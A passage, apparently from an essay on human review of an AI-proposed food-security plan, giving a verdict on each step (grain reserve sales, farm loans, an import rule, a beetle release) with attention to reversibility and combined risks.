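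The import rule has a similar weakness. A drought could ruin the country's harvest and also lead its neighbours to ban exports. The reserve would then have to cover both losses at once, so the 17 months calculated for an export ban alone would be an overestimate.

To catch such combinations, the government could keep one register of approved plans and the assumptions each one depends on. The register would total the plans' demands on anything they share, such as the reserve, and one named official would be responsible for each total. Leveson warns that when several controllers are in charge of the same process, each may assume that another is handling it, or they may give conflicting orders. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control told one crew to descend while the crew's own collision-avoidance system told them to climb.

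A register would cover only one government's plans. If two countries' AI systems bought from the same exporter in the same month, the reviewers might not know until the price rose. Governments could share their registers, but each would have a reason to keep its purchases secret. A reviewer can only treat other countries' plans as another unknown in the model and keep a larger reserve.

### A verdict on each step

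Reviewers should approve the reserve sales for six months, with conditions. The agency may sell up to 20,000 tonnes a month once it has moved some grain to the poor districts and rehearsed stopping the sales, from the first price check to the last delivery. If the rehearsal takes 15 days or more, the sales should not begin.

Reviewers should approve the farm loans for 2,000 farms and one harvest. Repayments should fall when the price of grain falls, so that farmers don't go bankrupt if the rest of the plan works and lowers the price. The bank should lend to more farms only if the harvest rises by enough to cover the repayments.

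The cabinet should postpone the import rule because it adds little to the expected benefit and depends on the decisions of foreign governments. The cabinet could propose it again after the harvest, once it has a contract with a second supplier and has worked out how long the reserve would last if a drought and an export ban happened at the same time.

**The reviewer should refuse the beetle's release but allow the greenhouse tests.** Refusal also does harm, because the moth will go on destroying crops. But even a perfect record in the greenhouse wouldn't make a release reversible. The developers could instead breed beetles that die out within a season, as Target Malaria did with its first mosquitoes. They would have to release new beetles every year, but the reviewer could then put a number in the "reverse" column.

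The remaining steps will probably not cut the price by a tenth in two years. The AI may object that the full plan would have worked, and it may be right, but the reviewer has no way to check.
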